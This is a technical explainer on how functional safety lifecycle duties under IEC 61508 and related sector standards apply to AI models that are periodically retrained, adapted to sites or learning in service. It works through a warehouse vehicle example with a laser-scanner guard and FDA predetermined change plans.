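# Safety lifecycle duties for continuously retrained AI systems, from planning to decommissioning

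## The safety lifecycle and the ways an AI system can change

A safety lifecycle is the ordered series of stages, from first concept to removal from service, for which a safety standard sets duties. The best-known version is in IEC 61508, a seven-part standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. Process plants, railways, machine builders and carmakers use sector standards that are based on it or closely related to it. The lifecycle suits equipment that stays as built until someone decides to change it. But suppliers retrain many AI systems on new data every month or so, and a few systems alter themselves while they run. Some of the lifecycle duties apply to these systems unchanged, but it is not obvious how to comply with others.

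### Hazard, risk and safety integrity

A driverless vehicle that moves pallets around a warehouse has a camera and a trained model that detects people in the picture and makes the vehicle brake. A hazard is a potential source of harm, in this case a heavy vehicle in motion. A hazardous event is a departure from normal operation that may end in an accident if nothing stops it, such as the vehicle driving on towards someone in its path. Risk combines what can go wrong, how often it happens and how bad the result would be. Engineers define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Some risk always remains, so somebody has to decide how much is tolerable.

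Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system acting correctly when needed. It includes the vehicle's braking for people but not a steel barrier between the aisle and the footpath, because the barrier works without detecting or doing anything. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a compendium for students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, makes much the same distinction and excludes firewalls and dikes.

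A safety function is a single protective task, such as braking for a person. IEC 61508 grades the reliability that a safety function needs on a scale of four safety integrity levels (SILs). The measure is the probability that the function fails when needed if it has to act less than once a year on average, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour if it has to act at least once a year or continuously. A warehouse vehicle meets people many times in a shift, so the hourly rates in the right-hand column apply to its braking function.

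| SIL | Average probability of failure when needed (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

A SIL applies to a function, not to a device. A higher SIL requires more work, since a SIL 3 function must meet stricter rules for hardware, software, procedures and tools than a SIL 1 function.

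The figures cover less than they seem to, because engineers can estimate how often hardware wears out or breaks at random, but design faults, including those in software, do not follow a known failure rate. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the standard's third edition, states that the probability of such systematic failures usually cannot be calculated. A developer may still claim the target figure after meeting all the requirements. A trained model's errors are mostly systematic, since every vehicle with the same model will tend to miss the same person in the same picture. A SIL claim for the camera function would therefore depend heavily on how the supplier built and tested the model.

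### What an approval refers to

Validation means showing that the finished system meets its safety requirements in its intended use. Verification is narrower and checks the output of one lifecycle stage against the requirements for that stage. Machine-learning engineers use "validation" differently. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes it as the frequent evaluation of a model during training, which the development team carries out to calibrate the training algorithm. A model can go through this process hundreds of times without being validated in the safety sense.

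A safety approval must also refer to an exact, identified configuration, called the baseline. This consists of the weights (the numbers that training sets inside the model), the code, the data and the hardware. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for everything that a developer shows to the certifier, including the model, the software before and after it, the safety case, and the documents behind each piece of evidence.

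A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the vehicle, it might start with a top claim ("the vehicle does not strike people in the aisles of this warehouse") and break it into smaller claims about detection range and braking distance, supported by individual test reports. IEC 61508 does not require a safety case, but a note in IEC's 2025 draft offers it as one way to show conformity.

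### The sixteen stages

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 for the third edition, and Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* (2026), an entry in a third-party catalogue of standards, still lists it as in development, with voting closing on 13 November 2026. The wording of individual duties here follows IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a draft of the first edition hosted on a third-party site, so it is not authoritative. Newer accounts describe the same overall lifecycle. The 2025 draft keeps the same clause headings for operation, modification and decommissioning, and Lundteigen also counts sixteen stages in the 2010 edition, numbered as follows.

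1. Concept. The team learns enough about the equipment, its surroundings and the relevant law to settle what the safety work must cover.
2. Overall scope definition. A boundary around the equipment, with a list of events to consider, gives the hazard analysis its subject.
3. Hazard and risk analysis. Analysts describe the hazardous events, the sequences that lead to them and the risk of each, and the safety requirements start from that description.
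4. Overall safety requirements. A specification names the safety functions and the risk reduction each must achieve, ready for allocation.
5. Safety requirements allocation. Designers assign each function to a particular system, with a SIL, and so fix the target for everyone who plans or builds.
6. Operation and maintenance planning. Operators get their routine tests, operating limits and record-keeping rules for stage 14.
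7. Validation planning. The people who will validate the system get their methods, test conditions and pass criteria for stage 13.
8. Installation and commissioning planning. Installers get their schedule, procedures and order of work for stage 12.
9. System safety requirements specification. Designers turn the allocated functions into a detailed specification from which to build.
10. Realisation. Developers deliver the system with confirmation that it meets that specification.
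11. Other risk reduction measures. Those responsible for barriers, mechanical guards and the like confirm that these meet their own requirements before everything comes together on site.
12. Installation and commissioning. A complete working system, with a record of the failures found and resolved, goes forward to validation.
13. Overall safety validation. Confirmation that the systems together meet the overall safety requirements gives operators a known starting point.
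14. Operation, maintenance and repair. Operators keep a dated record of tests, faults and every occasion on which a safety function had to act, and this record can prompt requests for change.
15. Modification and retrofit. After an impact analysis (a study of what a change could do to safety), an authorised change sends the work back to an earlier stage.
16. Decommissioning or disposal. The owner analyses the effect of withdrawal before taking the system out of service, and leaves a record of what was done and why it was safe.

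The 1997 draft does not have this separate stage 9. Its stage 9 is realisation, and it splits the other protective measures between stages 10 and 11, so the total number of stages is the same. Management, verification and independent assessment continue through every stage, and teams often move back and forth between stages instead of following them in numbered order.

### The assumption behind the sequence

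The sequence makes sense only if, between authorised modifications, the system in service is the one that engineers validated. Several duties in IEC's 1997 draft work together to ensure this. The validation record must identify the configuration of the item under test. Managers must specify how to identify every hardware and software part uniquely, and how to keep unauthorised items out of service. A modification may start only with an authorised request that sets out the change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. Without these controls, engineers could not be sure that test results from stage 13 applied to the equipment running at stage 14.

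The worry behind such controls is older than machine learning. Lundteigen recalls that when programmable controllers reached industry in the 1980s, many safety engineers preferred hardwired relays, partly because software was easier to modify and each update might introduce a new fault. IEC 61508 allows software changes, provided that each one is requested, analysed and authorised.

Equipment changes between modifications as sensors get dirty and brakes wear. Maintenance restores the part to the condition in which it passed its tests, whereas retraining puts a different model into the vehicle. The 1997 draft requires the maintenance plan to distinguish maintenance from modification. Under that distinction, a new set of weights looks like a modification, even when retraining is a monthly routine, though machine-learning engineers often call it maintenance.

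A safety argument can also fail while the model's weights stay fixed. Cheng and colleagues point out that corridor widths and vehicle speeds differ between factories, so moving an unchanged model from one shop floor to another can undo its safety argument. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a proposed assurance framework for robots, lists changes that can invalidate a claim without an obvious failure, including recalibrated sensors, new payloads, new users and model replacement. Conditions can also change gradually. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct outputs, that makes a model's past test results less relevant. New work clothing or dimmer lamps could be enough to cause it. The 1997 draft partly addresses this by requiring procedures for checking whether demand and failure rates in operation match the design assumptions.

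The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that certification based solely on a snapshot taken before deployment fits learning systems poorly. The fit is worse for systems that learn during operation, because there is no pause in which to test each change before it takes effect. A supplier who retrains offline can test each new snapshot before release.

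### Four patterns of change

Ashmore and colleagues divide updates to deployed models into offline maintenance and online learning. That split is too coarse for safety duties, because offline changes differ a good deal in who decides on them and how many versions they produce.

| Pattern | Who decides | When | Is there a separate version to test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | The supplier | On a calendar, for example monthly | Yes, one per release |
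| Monitor-triggered retraining | Whoever set the trigger, with or without a later human approval | When a reading crosses a limit | Yes, on dates that nobody can schedule |
| Adaptation to a site or user | The supplier, installer or customer | At installation, or when the site or user changes | Yes, one per site or user |
| In-service learning | The designer, in advance, by choosing the learning rule and its limits | During operation | No, unless someone freezes a copy |

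Periodic retraining means training a new version of a model offline on newer data, then releasing it to replace the old one. The supplier can hold back the new version until testing is finished. Meanwhile, the old model stays in service with whatever weaknesses prompted the update.

Retraining can also start with a monitor's signal, and it ends in the same kind of release. Cheng and colleagues mention near-collisions and unfamiliar camera images as signals that could trigger a change analysis. Such signals tend to come after conditions in the warehouse have changed, when the stored test images are least likely to resemble it. If the pipeline then trains and releases a model without human approval, the only human decision was the choice of trigger and acceptance test, perhaps a year earlier.

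Adapting a model to each site or user creates many versions at the same time, rather than one after another. For example, a supplier with fifty customers might tune the people detector on footage from each customer's building, producing fifty models. Tests on the shared parent model remain useful, but none of the fifty is the exact model that passed them.

With in-service learning, the system changes its own parameters while it operates, with no separate release step. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes this modification as a process that the provider can bound but not fully predict. Engineers usually rerun old tests after a change to see whether anything has got worse, but *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) argues that this presumes a stable state, which a continually learning model never reaches. If an engineer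 freezes a copy every night and tests it, the live system will have changed by the time the results arrive. If the operator puts the tested copy into service instead of the live one, the process becomes periodic retraining.

Labels are a poor guide to how an AI system changes. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) contrasts a "locked" device with a "lifelong learning" one, but its example of a change to the learning device is retraining on additional data under a plan the regulator has already cleared, which can be ordinary periodic retraining. The important distinction is whether, before a change takes effect, a fixed copy of the updated system exists and someone has the chance to refuse it.

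How common each pattern is in safety-related products is poorly documented. The August 2026 taxonomy of adaptation techniques treats retraining on newer data as the basic maintenance operation for every type of model, because drift affects them all. This supports the view that offline retraining is common, whether a schedule or a monitor triggers it. Site adaptation is plausibly common too where buildings differ as much as factories do. In-service learning appears to be rare, though this is inferred from indirect evidence rather than measured. In April 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law* still listed competence criteria for assessors of systems that learn in service as unfinished work, which suggests that few such systems have passed formal safety assessment.

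### The warehouse vehicle in two designs

The supplier of the warehouse vehicle uses periodic retraining. Each month it collects footage from the vehicles in service, trains a new version of the people detector offline and releases it to the fleet. The case is close to a real one from Cheng and colleagues at Fraunhofer and Siemens, who built their prototype assurance tool around camera-based emergency braking on a factory vehicle.

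Their work also shows that the detector can fail in two ways, by missing a person or by braking for something that is not there. They treat a false stop as a mere nuisance only because they assume that whatever follows the vehicle keeps a safe enough distance to avoid hitting it from behind. A new version of the detector may well reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

In design A, nothing else on the vehicle will apply the brake if the camera model misses someone. Every monthly version must therefore provide all of the required risk reduction, assuming that the standards allow a trained model in that role at all. Lundteigen gives a safety system an operating life of 10 to 30 years, long enough for well over a hundred versions of the detector.

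In design B, an independent laser scanner also stops the vehicle. The scanner measures distance, and its conventional logic applies the brake when any object, whether a person or a pallet, comes too close. It is a fixed guard, an unchanging protection that overrides or stops the learned component, and the monthly release does not alter it.

Under IEC's 1997 draft, however, designers may treat two protections as independent in the allocation only if they use different principles and technologies, are physically separate, and share no test procedures or parts whose failure could disable both. A scanner and a camera model clearly work on different principles, but they share a brake, so the designers would need an analysis showing that a joint failure is sufficiently unlikely.

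Unlike design A, design B also lets the designers assign the safety function to the scanner and treat the camera model as part of the ordinary control system, with no SIL of its own. The 1997 draft requires the control system to be separate from the protection, and the designers must take the control system's foreseeable dangerous failures into account. The dangerous failure rate they claim for it must be no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour, and they must support that rate with data, for instance from operating experience in a similar application. With a model that changes every month, most of that experience will come from versions no longer in service.

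## Frozen and self-changing models: what the standards accept

One objection to the current month's people detector is that it has too little operating data. A broader form of this objection would rule out approving any retrained system.

1. A safety approval applies to a fixed, identified item.
2. A continuously retrained system is not a fixed item.
3. Therefore a continuously retrained system cannot hold a safety approval.

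The conclusion follows if "item" means the same thing in both premises. Some standards accept the argument and allow only frozen models. Others try to keep something other than the weights fixed.

### The fixed-item argument

Premise 1 rests on the fact that a test result is evidence about the weights tested, and applying it to any other weights needs a further argument. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually cited as TR 5469, explains that as a model goes on improving, its behaviour moves away from the behaviour that engineers rigorously tested, which undermines the verification and validation behind its safety claim. ISO/IEC also warns that continued training can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions, so a model may get better on average while getting worse on rare cases. For example, a thousand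 new clips of people walking upright could leave the warehouse detector slightly worse at recognising someone who kneels beside a pallet.

The premise is too strong, however, if it means that nothing may vary. Safety engineers have long approved programs whose behaviour depends on data loaded later. A railway signalling supplier, for example, can install one program at many stations and give each its own track layout. The draft software part of IEC 61508's third edition (IEC, 2025) includes guidance on systems configured by application data, and a separate annex on data-driven systems. Such arrangements work because an engineer can say what each entry means and which values are acceptable, which nobody can do for one weight among millions in a neural network. An approval can therefore allow variation within known limits, but it is an open question whether anyone can state such limits for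 a retrained network.

Premise 2 is true for in-service learning, since the weights at noon may differ from the weights at nine, but it is false for periodic retraining. The supplier updates the people detector every month, but the March version is as fixed as any other software until the April version replaces it. The argument wrongly concludes that no version is fixed because the product line changes.

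### Fixing the version, the process or the boundary

A supplier who freezes each version treats every release as a new baseline with its own evidence. The supplier accepts premise 1 in full and needs no new kind of approval, but assessing every version takes a lot of time and work. Tuning the detector for fifty customers and retraining it monthly produces 600 models a year. If an independent assessment takes three months, a version is three releases old by the time it passes. This burden falls only if evidence from one version can support the next.

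When the process is fixed, approval applies to the procedure that produces models rather than to the model itself. That procedure includes the rules for collecting data, the training code, the acceptance tests and the limits on what may change. Regulators who approve planned changes in advance rely on this idea. ISO/IEC provides one tool for it, a process failure mode and effects analysis for offline training, in which analysts examine how each step of the procedure could go wrong. Manufacturers already use this kind of analysis on production lines, which explains its appeal, but trained models are harder to check than manufactured parts. An inspector can measure how much bolts vary from a known design, while two models from the same pipeline can have the same average accuracy and still fail on different people. Most of the assurance therefore depends on having acceptance tests that would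 catch a bad model.

The third option lets the model change within a fixed boundary. The approval applies to a conventional guard, such as design B's laser scanner, so the safety argument no longer depends on the model making correct decisions. It still depends on how often the model's errors trigger the guard.

A model that learns in service has no separate version to freeze. Its process could in principle be fixed, but that process would be a learning rule acting on data nobody has inspected. The most promising way to give such a system a safety role is therefore to rely on the boundary, provided that the guard is adequate whatever the model learns.

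### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO/IEC classifies AI in safety-related systems by the kind of technology and by how designers use it. The technology falls into one of three classes. Developers can build and review class I technology with existing functional safety standards. According to *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026), those standards cover class II only in part and do not work for class III.

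The class depends largely on how well people understand what the model represents. Where a known scientific relationship links inputs to outputs, as in a formula that predicts stopping distance from speed and load, ISO/IEC expects a transparent and sufficiently complete model, and engineers can show that it meets functional safety requirements. There is no comparable theory for identifying a person from patterns of pixels. A small decision tree that a reviewer can read branch by branch might qualify as class I, but a deep network that detects people is plausibly class II at best.

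For technology that cannot directly meet existing standards, ISO/IEC proposes a "three-stage realization principle" that covers creating the model, validating it and executing it. Engineers select the properties that matter at each stage and derive acceptance criteria from them. Monthly retraining repeats the creation and validation stages, but the execution stage can stay much the same if the new weights run in the same software on the same hardware.

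The usage level describes how close the AI is to the safety function. The table's right-hand column gives examples from the warehouse vehicle.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | Design A's detector, which commands the brake |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A diagnostic model that tells a technician the camera lens is dirty |
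| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A model that labels training images for design A's detector |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions by the function | A model that suggests tests for a display that only advises the driver |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | Design B's detector |
| D | Outside the safety function and, through segregation and control, without effect on it | A model that counts pallets for the stock records |

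Retraining a model can affect safety even if that model never runs on a vehicle. If the supplier also updates the labelling model, for example, its new mistakes enter the next detector's training data.

Design B's detector belongs at level C because ISO/IEC's example for that level is an AI technique that increases or decreases the demand rate on a safety system. A demand is an occasion when the safety function has to act. Here, the scanner must stop the vehicle when the detector misses someone, but not when the detector brakes in time. Level D would require the detector to have no effect on the demand rate.

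The difference between levels C and D is easy to overlook. Flehmig and colleagues designed an AI system to help operators during the transfer of compressed hydrogen to a ship. It estimates how fast hydrogen is leaking and forecasts where the gas will spread. An independent emergency shutdown closes valves and stops pumps once the concentration reaches the flammable limit. They put their system at level D because the shutdown works without it. Yet they also want the system to let operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown, which would reduce the number of demands on the shutdown. By ISO/IEC's example, that looks more like level C. The choice matters for self-changing models because Flehmig and colleagues also state that level D permits online updating. An update that made the forecasts worse could wrongly reassure operators and leave more leaks for the shutdown to handle.

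Neither the class nor the level records how often a model changes. ISO/IEC covers learning from the environment separately, among the risk factors, so a frozen detector and the versions that replace it each month could all have the same class and level. A class II rating given to one version should not automatically carry over to a model that learns in service, because many of the methods that support the rating need a fixed version to examine.

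### The draft third edition of IEC 61508

TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, but the third edition of IEC 61508 would put its classes into a standard that certifiers use. The scope of the Part 1 draft includes "software technology class I", and class II in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification under development. Class III appears only in a note, which allows the SIL concept to be applied to the hardware that runs algorithms of any class. A supplier could therefore claim a SIL for the computer that runs a class III detector without claiming one for the detector.

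The Part 3 draft, which covers software, conflicts with Part 1. Its scope clause lists classes I, II and III as covered. It attaches no condition to class II or III, only a note that refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for further details. Taken alone, the clause would allow the technology that Part 1 leaves out.

A drafting error seems more likely than a decision to accept class III. Part 1 cites clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of Part 4 for the definitions, while Part 3 cites clauses 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. In the contents list of the Part 4 draft, clause 3.2.17 is the verification of software tools, so at least one cross-reference in Part 1 appears to be wrong. The foreword to the Part 3 draft also limits its AI content to references to outside guidance, so even if the clause does bring class III within scope, IEC supplies no method for assuring it. Since IEC does not certify products, independent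 certification bodies would have to decide what the clause permits.

After those drafts, IEC registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June 2026, and the final votes on Parts 1, 2 and 3 were due to close on 13 November 2026. The summary of changes for the final Part 1 mentions a clarification of scope on artificial intelligence. The summary for Part 3 does not mention the classes, so they may or may not have been corrected.

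TS 22440 is further from publication. Comments closed on 11 April 2026 on the committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples. Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft in October. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's entry for Part 1, describes requirements for AI inside a safety function, for AI used to develop one, and for conventional functions that keep an AI system safe. If IEC 61508 appears in early 2027 as expected, it may refer class II developers to requirements not yet published in final form. This would affect design B less than design A, because the scanner's conventional logic can follow existing requirements.

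### Positions in road vehicles, aviation, rail and medicine

Carmakers have their own specification, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates battery charge, engineers use it with two other standards. ISO 26262 covers hardware and systematic faults, and ISO 21448 covers functions that fall short even though nothing has broken, as when a camera cannot see well enough. Engineers first decide where ISO 26262 still applies and where ISO/PAS 8800 has to adapt it. They then allocate AI safety requirements to an "AI system", an element that contains one or more AI components.

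That allocation helps with retraining because a new battery model changes one identified element, and the carmaker can keep the existing evidence for the rest of the vehicle as long as the assumptions about that element still hold. The allocation does not make evidence for the new model itself easier to obtain. The case study lists reasons why an AI system may fall short of its requirements, including unsuitable data, poor generalisation to new conditions and too little evidence of compliance. Any of these can recur with each version.

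The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited the guidance in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, also began with offline training in their joint process standard for AI, ARP6983/ED-324. These limits apply to the first round of documents, and EASA planned to extend its guidance later. They exclude learning in flight but allow periodic retraining, as long as the applicant shows that each new frozen model is acceptable.

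Railways are at an earlier stage. The AI amendment to EN 50716, the European railway software standard, is still a draft, so suppliers cannot rely on it to claim conformity. A model that advises a depot on maintenance could still be used in the meantime with conventional protection around it, but a model that decides when a train must brake would be much harder to justify.

Guidance for medical devices deals with learning more directly. ISO/TS 24971-2, published in 2026, explains how to apply the sector's risk-management standard, ISO 14971, to machine learning. It covers continuous learning but excludes large language models. "Continuous learning" can mean periodic retraining as well as in-service learning, as "lifelong learning" can in radiology. Guidance on analysing the risks of a self-changing device does not amount to a regulator's permission to sell one. If a hospital wants a language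 model to draft clinical advice, the manufacturer has to justify a risk method for it without this document.

None of these sectors has a general route to acceptance for a model that modifies itself while it alone performs a safety function. They differ mainly in how much provision they make for suppliers who retrain models offline.

### "Self-evolving behaviour" in the Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, as well as machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers of other safety components can in many cases assess conformity themselves, so who has to approve a product depends on how this phrase is interpreted.

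On the broad reading, it covers any trained model. Machine learning produces behaviour from data instead of a programmer's rules, and in that sense the behaviour evolved before the product went on sale. The Regulation's recitals support this reading because they base the stricter treatment on characteristics such as dependence on data and opacity. A frozen network has both, so there is little reason to exempt it merely because its weights no longer change.

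On the narrow reading, the phrase covers only a system that keeps learning after sale. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", and it keeps that term from being redundant, since "using machine learning approaches" alone would have covered every trained model. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to assess hazards that may arise from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour over its life, which makes most sense if the behaviour can change in use.

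The narrow reading is awkward, however, because it would let a large frozen network be the only thing between a vehicle and a person without independent assessment, yet require that assessment for a modest controller that adjusts one parameter as it runs. Periodic retraining is also hard to classify under either reading. The detector changes after sale, but the supplier changes it, so it is doubtful that "self" applies. The word fits better if the vehicle's own data triggers retraining and the new version installs itself without human approval.

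The detector in design A ensures a safety function, so the broad reading requires an independent body to assess it, while the narrow reading might not. The detector in design B probably falls outside the category under both readings, because the scanner provides the safety function. A supplier of design A who wants to avoid a dispute can plan for the broad reading and accept an outside assessment. Whether each retrained version then counts as a substantial modification is a separate legal question.

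### How a fixed guard works

The idea of guarding a complicated controller with a simple one predates the current interest in machine learning. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs a controller that performs well but is hard to verify with a simpler one that engineers can verify. One of its examples is the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used control laws from the older 747. Later research on learned controllers often calls this approach runtime assurance. It works in four steps.

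1. A monitor measures the quantities on which safety depends. For the warehouse vehicle, these are its speed and the distance to the nearest object ahead.
2. Switching logic compares the readings with a limit set in advance. The limit has to leave enough room for the fallback to succeed.
3. If the readings cross the limit, the fallback takes over. The scanner's logic applies the brake, whatever the camera model recommends.
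4. The model regains control only after the system meets a stated condition, such as a clear path and a manual reset.

Most of the difficulty lies in the limit. A vehicle travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, this is 0.45 + 1.125, or about 1.6 metres. Designers would add a margin for measurement error. If a heavier load reduces the deceleration to 0.75, the distance rises to 1.95 metres, and a guard set at 1.6 would act too late. The calculation does not contain the camera model at all, so retraining cannot make it wrong unless the new model changes how the vehicle drives, for instance by letting it go faster.

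For a machine with many interacting variables, Sha used a region instead of a distance. Let x be the list of the system's deviations from its desired state. The designers analyse the simple controller to find a matrix P such that, from any state with xᵀPx ≤ 1, the controller can bring the system back without breaking a safety limit. The switching logic must hand control to the simple controller before x leaves that region. It doesn't need to predict what the complex controller will do next, but it must allow for how far the system can move before the next check.

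According to Flehmig and colleagues, TR 5469 offers three architectural patterns that designers can combine. The first is a conventional backup, which may take a safe null action such as stopping. The second is a supervisor that restricts the model's outputs to a safe range. In the third, several models vote on the output. Voting alone does not provide a fixed guard if the supplier retrains all the models on the same footage, because they may share existing blind spots and acquire new ones together.

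The hydrogen system combines an input check, an independent monitor and a human supervisor, and keeps the emergency shutdown outside all three. Flehmig and colleagues point out that a fault in the input check or the monitor may cause unnecessary action but does not stop the shutdown from working. However, the forecast and the shutdown share sensors, so separate logic alone does not make them independent. A sensor that reads low could mislead the operators and delay the shutdown at the same time.

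A fixed guard also works only if simple equipment can measure the hazard. Flehmig and colleagues observe that a conventional controller may not reliably handle unstructured data such as that used for image segmentation, in which a model divides a picture into objects. The warehouse scanner avoids this difficulty by stopping the vehicle for every object, which means it also stops needlessly for pallets. A guard that had to stop for people but drive past pallets would need recognition, which would bring back the problem the designers wanted to avoid. Stopping must also be safe, as it usually is for a pallet vehicle. An aircraft in flight needs a fallback that keeps it flying.

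### What a worse camera model does to the scanner

Suppose that the scanner in design B fails on 1 demand in 1,000. The camera model handles nearly every encounter with a person, so the scanner has to act only 0.5 times a year, or once every two years. The expected number of dangerous events is

0.5 demands a year × 0.001 = 0.0005 a year,

or one in 2,000 years for a single vehicle. The supplier then retrains the camera model. The new version causes fewer false stops but misses more people, and demands on the scanner rise to 5 a year. The figure becomes

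5 demands a year × 0.001 = 0.005 a year,

or one in 200 years. Nobody has touched the scanner, and it has passed the same tests as before, but the risk is ten times higher.

The change in the camera model may look trivial. If the vehicle has to brake for someone 10,000 times a year, a rise from 0.5 to 5 misses a year lowers the detection rate from 99.995% to 99.95%. A test with 2,000 encounters would show an average of 0.1 misses for the old version and 1 for the new one, which is too small a difference to reveal the change reliably. But everyone in the warehouse might notice the drop in false stops, so the new version could seem a clear improvement.

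At 5 demands a year, the scanner also moves from IEC 61508's low-demand category to its high-demand category, which uses the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The original reliability calculation no longer gives the measure the standard requires, even though the hardware is identical.

This switch of measure reflects a limit of the simple multiplication, which assumes a fresh chance of 1 in 1,000 at every demand. That assumption suits a scanner that occasionally misses very dark clothing better than one with hidden hardware faults. If such faults arise 0.002 times a year and a yearly test reveals them, each lasts half a year on average, and the scanner is out of action 0.1% of the time, the same 1 in 1,000. At 5 demands a year, however, a person will usually need the scanner's protection before the test reveals the fault. If the first such event leads to a repair, each fault can cause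 at most one dangerous event. The tenfold rise in demands then increases dangerous events only about fourfold, from about 0.0004 to about 0.0016 a year.

The SIL may not reflect either increase. A failure probability of 1 in 1,000 is in the SIL 2 band for low demand, and a rate of 0.002 faults a year, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, is in the SIL 2 band for high demand. The scanner could stay at SIL 2 while the people around the vehicle faced several times the risk, because the SIL describes the scanner and not how often they depend on it.

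Retraining could also change the 1 in 1,000 figure. A scanner near the floor detects legs well but may miss a load that overhangs the aisle or a person on a raised platform. If the new camera model misses more people in positions that the scanner also sees poorly, the scanner will be needed more often and will be more likely to fail when it is. A supplier who relies on a fixed guard therefore has to check, for every release, how often the guard will be needed and in what situations. Under Design B, this check is easier than a full safety validation of the detector, because an error in the camera model harms someone only if the scanner also fails.

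## Planning: approving future changes before they are made

A fixed guard limits the harm that a bad version of the people detector can do, but somebody still has to decide each month whether the new version may go into service. That decision is easier if the supplier and an assessor have already agreed what every version must achieve, how to test it and which changes the supplier may make.

### Requirements that outlast a version

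The planning stages of IEC 61508 produce a hazard analysis, a set of safety requirements, a validation plan and a maintenance plan. Parts of each stay valid when the model's weights change.

| Planning output | Holds for every version | Expires with the version |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The vehicle drives on towards a person in its path | This detector often misses people in orange jackets |
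| Safety requirements | The distance and time within which the detector must recognise a person | The number of layers, or the values of particular weights |
| Validation plan | Test conditions, sample sizes and pass marks | Extra tests aimed at one version's known weaknesses |
| Maintenance plan | Lens cleaning, brake checks and record-keeping | Temporary speed limits where this version sees badly |

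The detection distance shows why requirements on behaviour still apply when the detector changes. At 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle needs about 1.6 metres to stop after the detector commands the brake. If the detector takes 0.3 seconds to recognise someone, the vehicle travels another 0.45 metres, and a half-metre margin brings the total to about 2.5 metres. The detector must therefore recognise a person at 2.5 metres or more, within 0.3 seconds. These figures depend on the vehicle's speed, load and brakes and on the time allowed for recognition, so they apply to every version of the detector. A larger network that took 0.5 seconds to recognise someone would fail the requirement, however accurate it was.

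A requirement that a vehicle's neural network have 50 layers would become obsolete at the first redesign, and meeting it would not show that the vehicle stops for people. Limits on architecture can still be useful in a change plan because they keep new versions similar enough for some of the old evidence to remain relevant.

Behavioural requirements are still imprecise, because the word "person" does not specify which images count. Planners can make them more precise by listing what the test images must include, such as people who kneel, carry boxes or stand half hidden behind a rack. The list will stay valid for many versions of the detector, but it may need revision when working practices in the warehouse change. The hazard analysis would also need revision if a later detector advised on steering as well, because that would bring new hazards.

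### The US plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a detailed scheme for approving model changes in advance. It calls a predetermined change plan a "predetermined change control plan". The current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The detailed wording here follows the December 2024 edition, which describes the same three-part plan and covers the same routes to market.

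Normally, a manufacturer must make a new submission before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change needs no new submission if it is consistent with a plan that FDA has approved or cleared. FDA may require suitable labelling, performance requirements for the changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. FDA's guidance on these plans is not binding.

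Section 515C covers two routes to market: premarket approval, which applies to the highest-risk devices, and the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA also accepts plans under a separate section of the Act through its De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with no such predecessor.

A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes and specifies how the device should perform after them.
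- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests in the protocol will control those risks.

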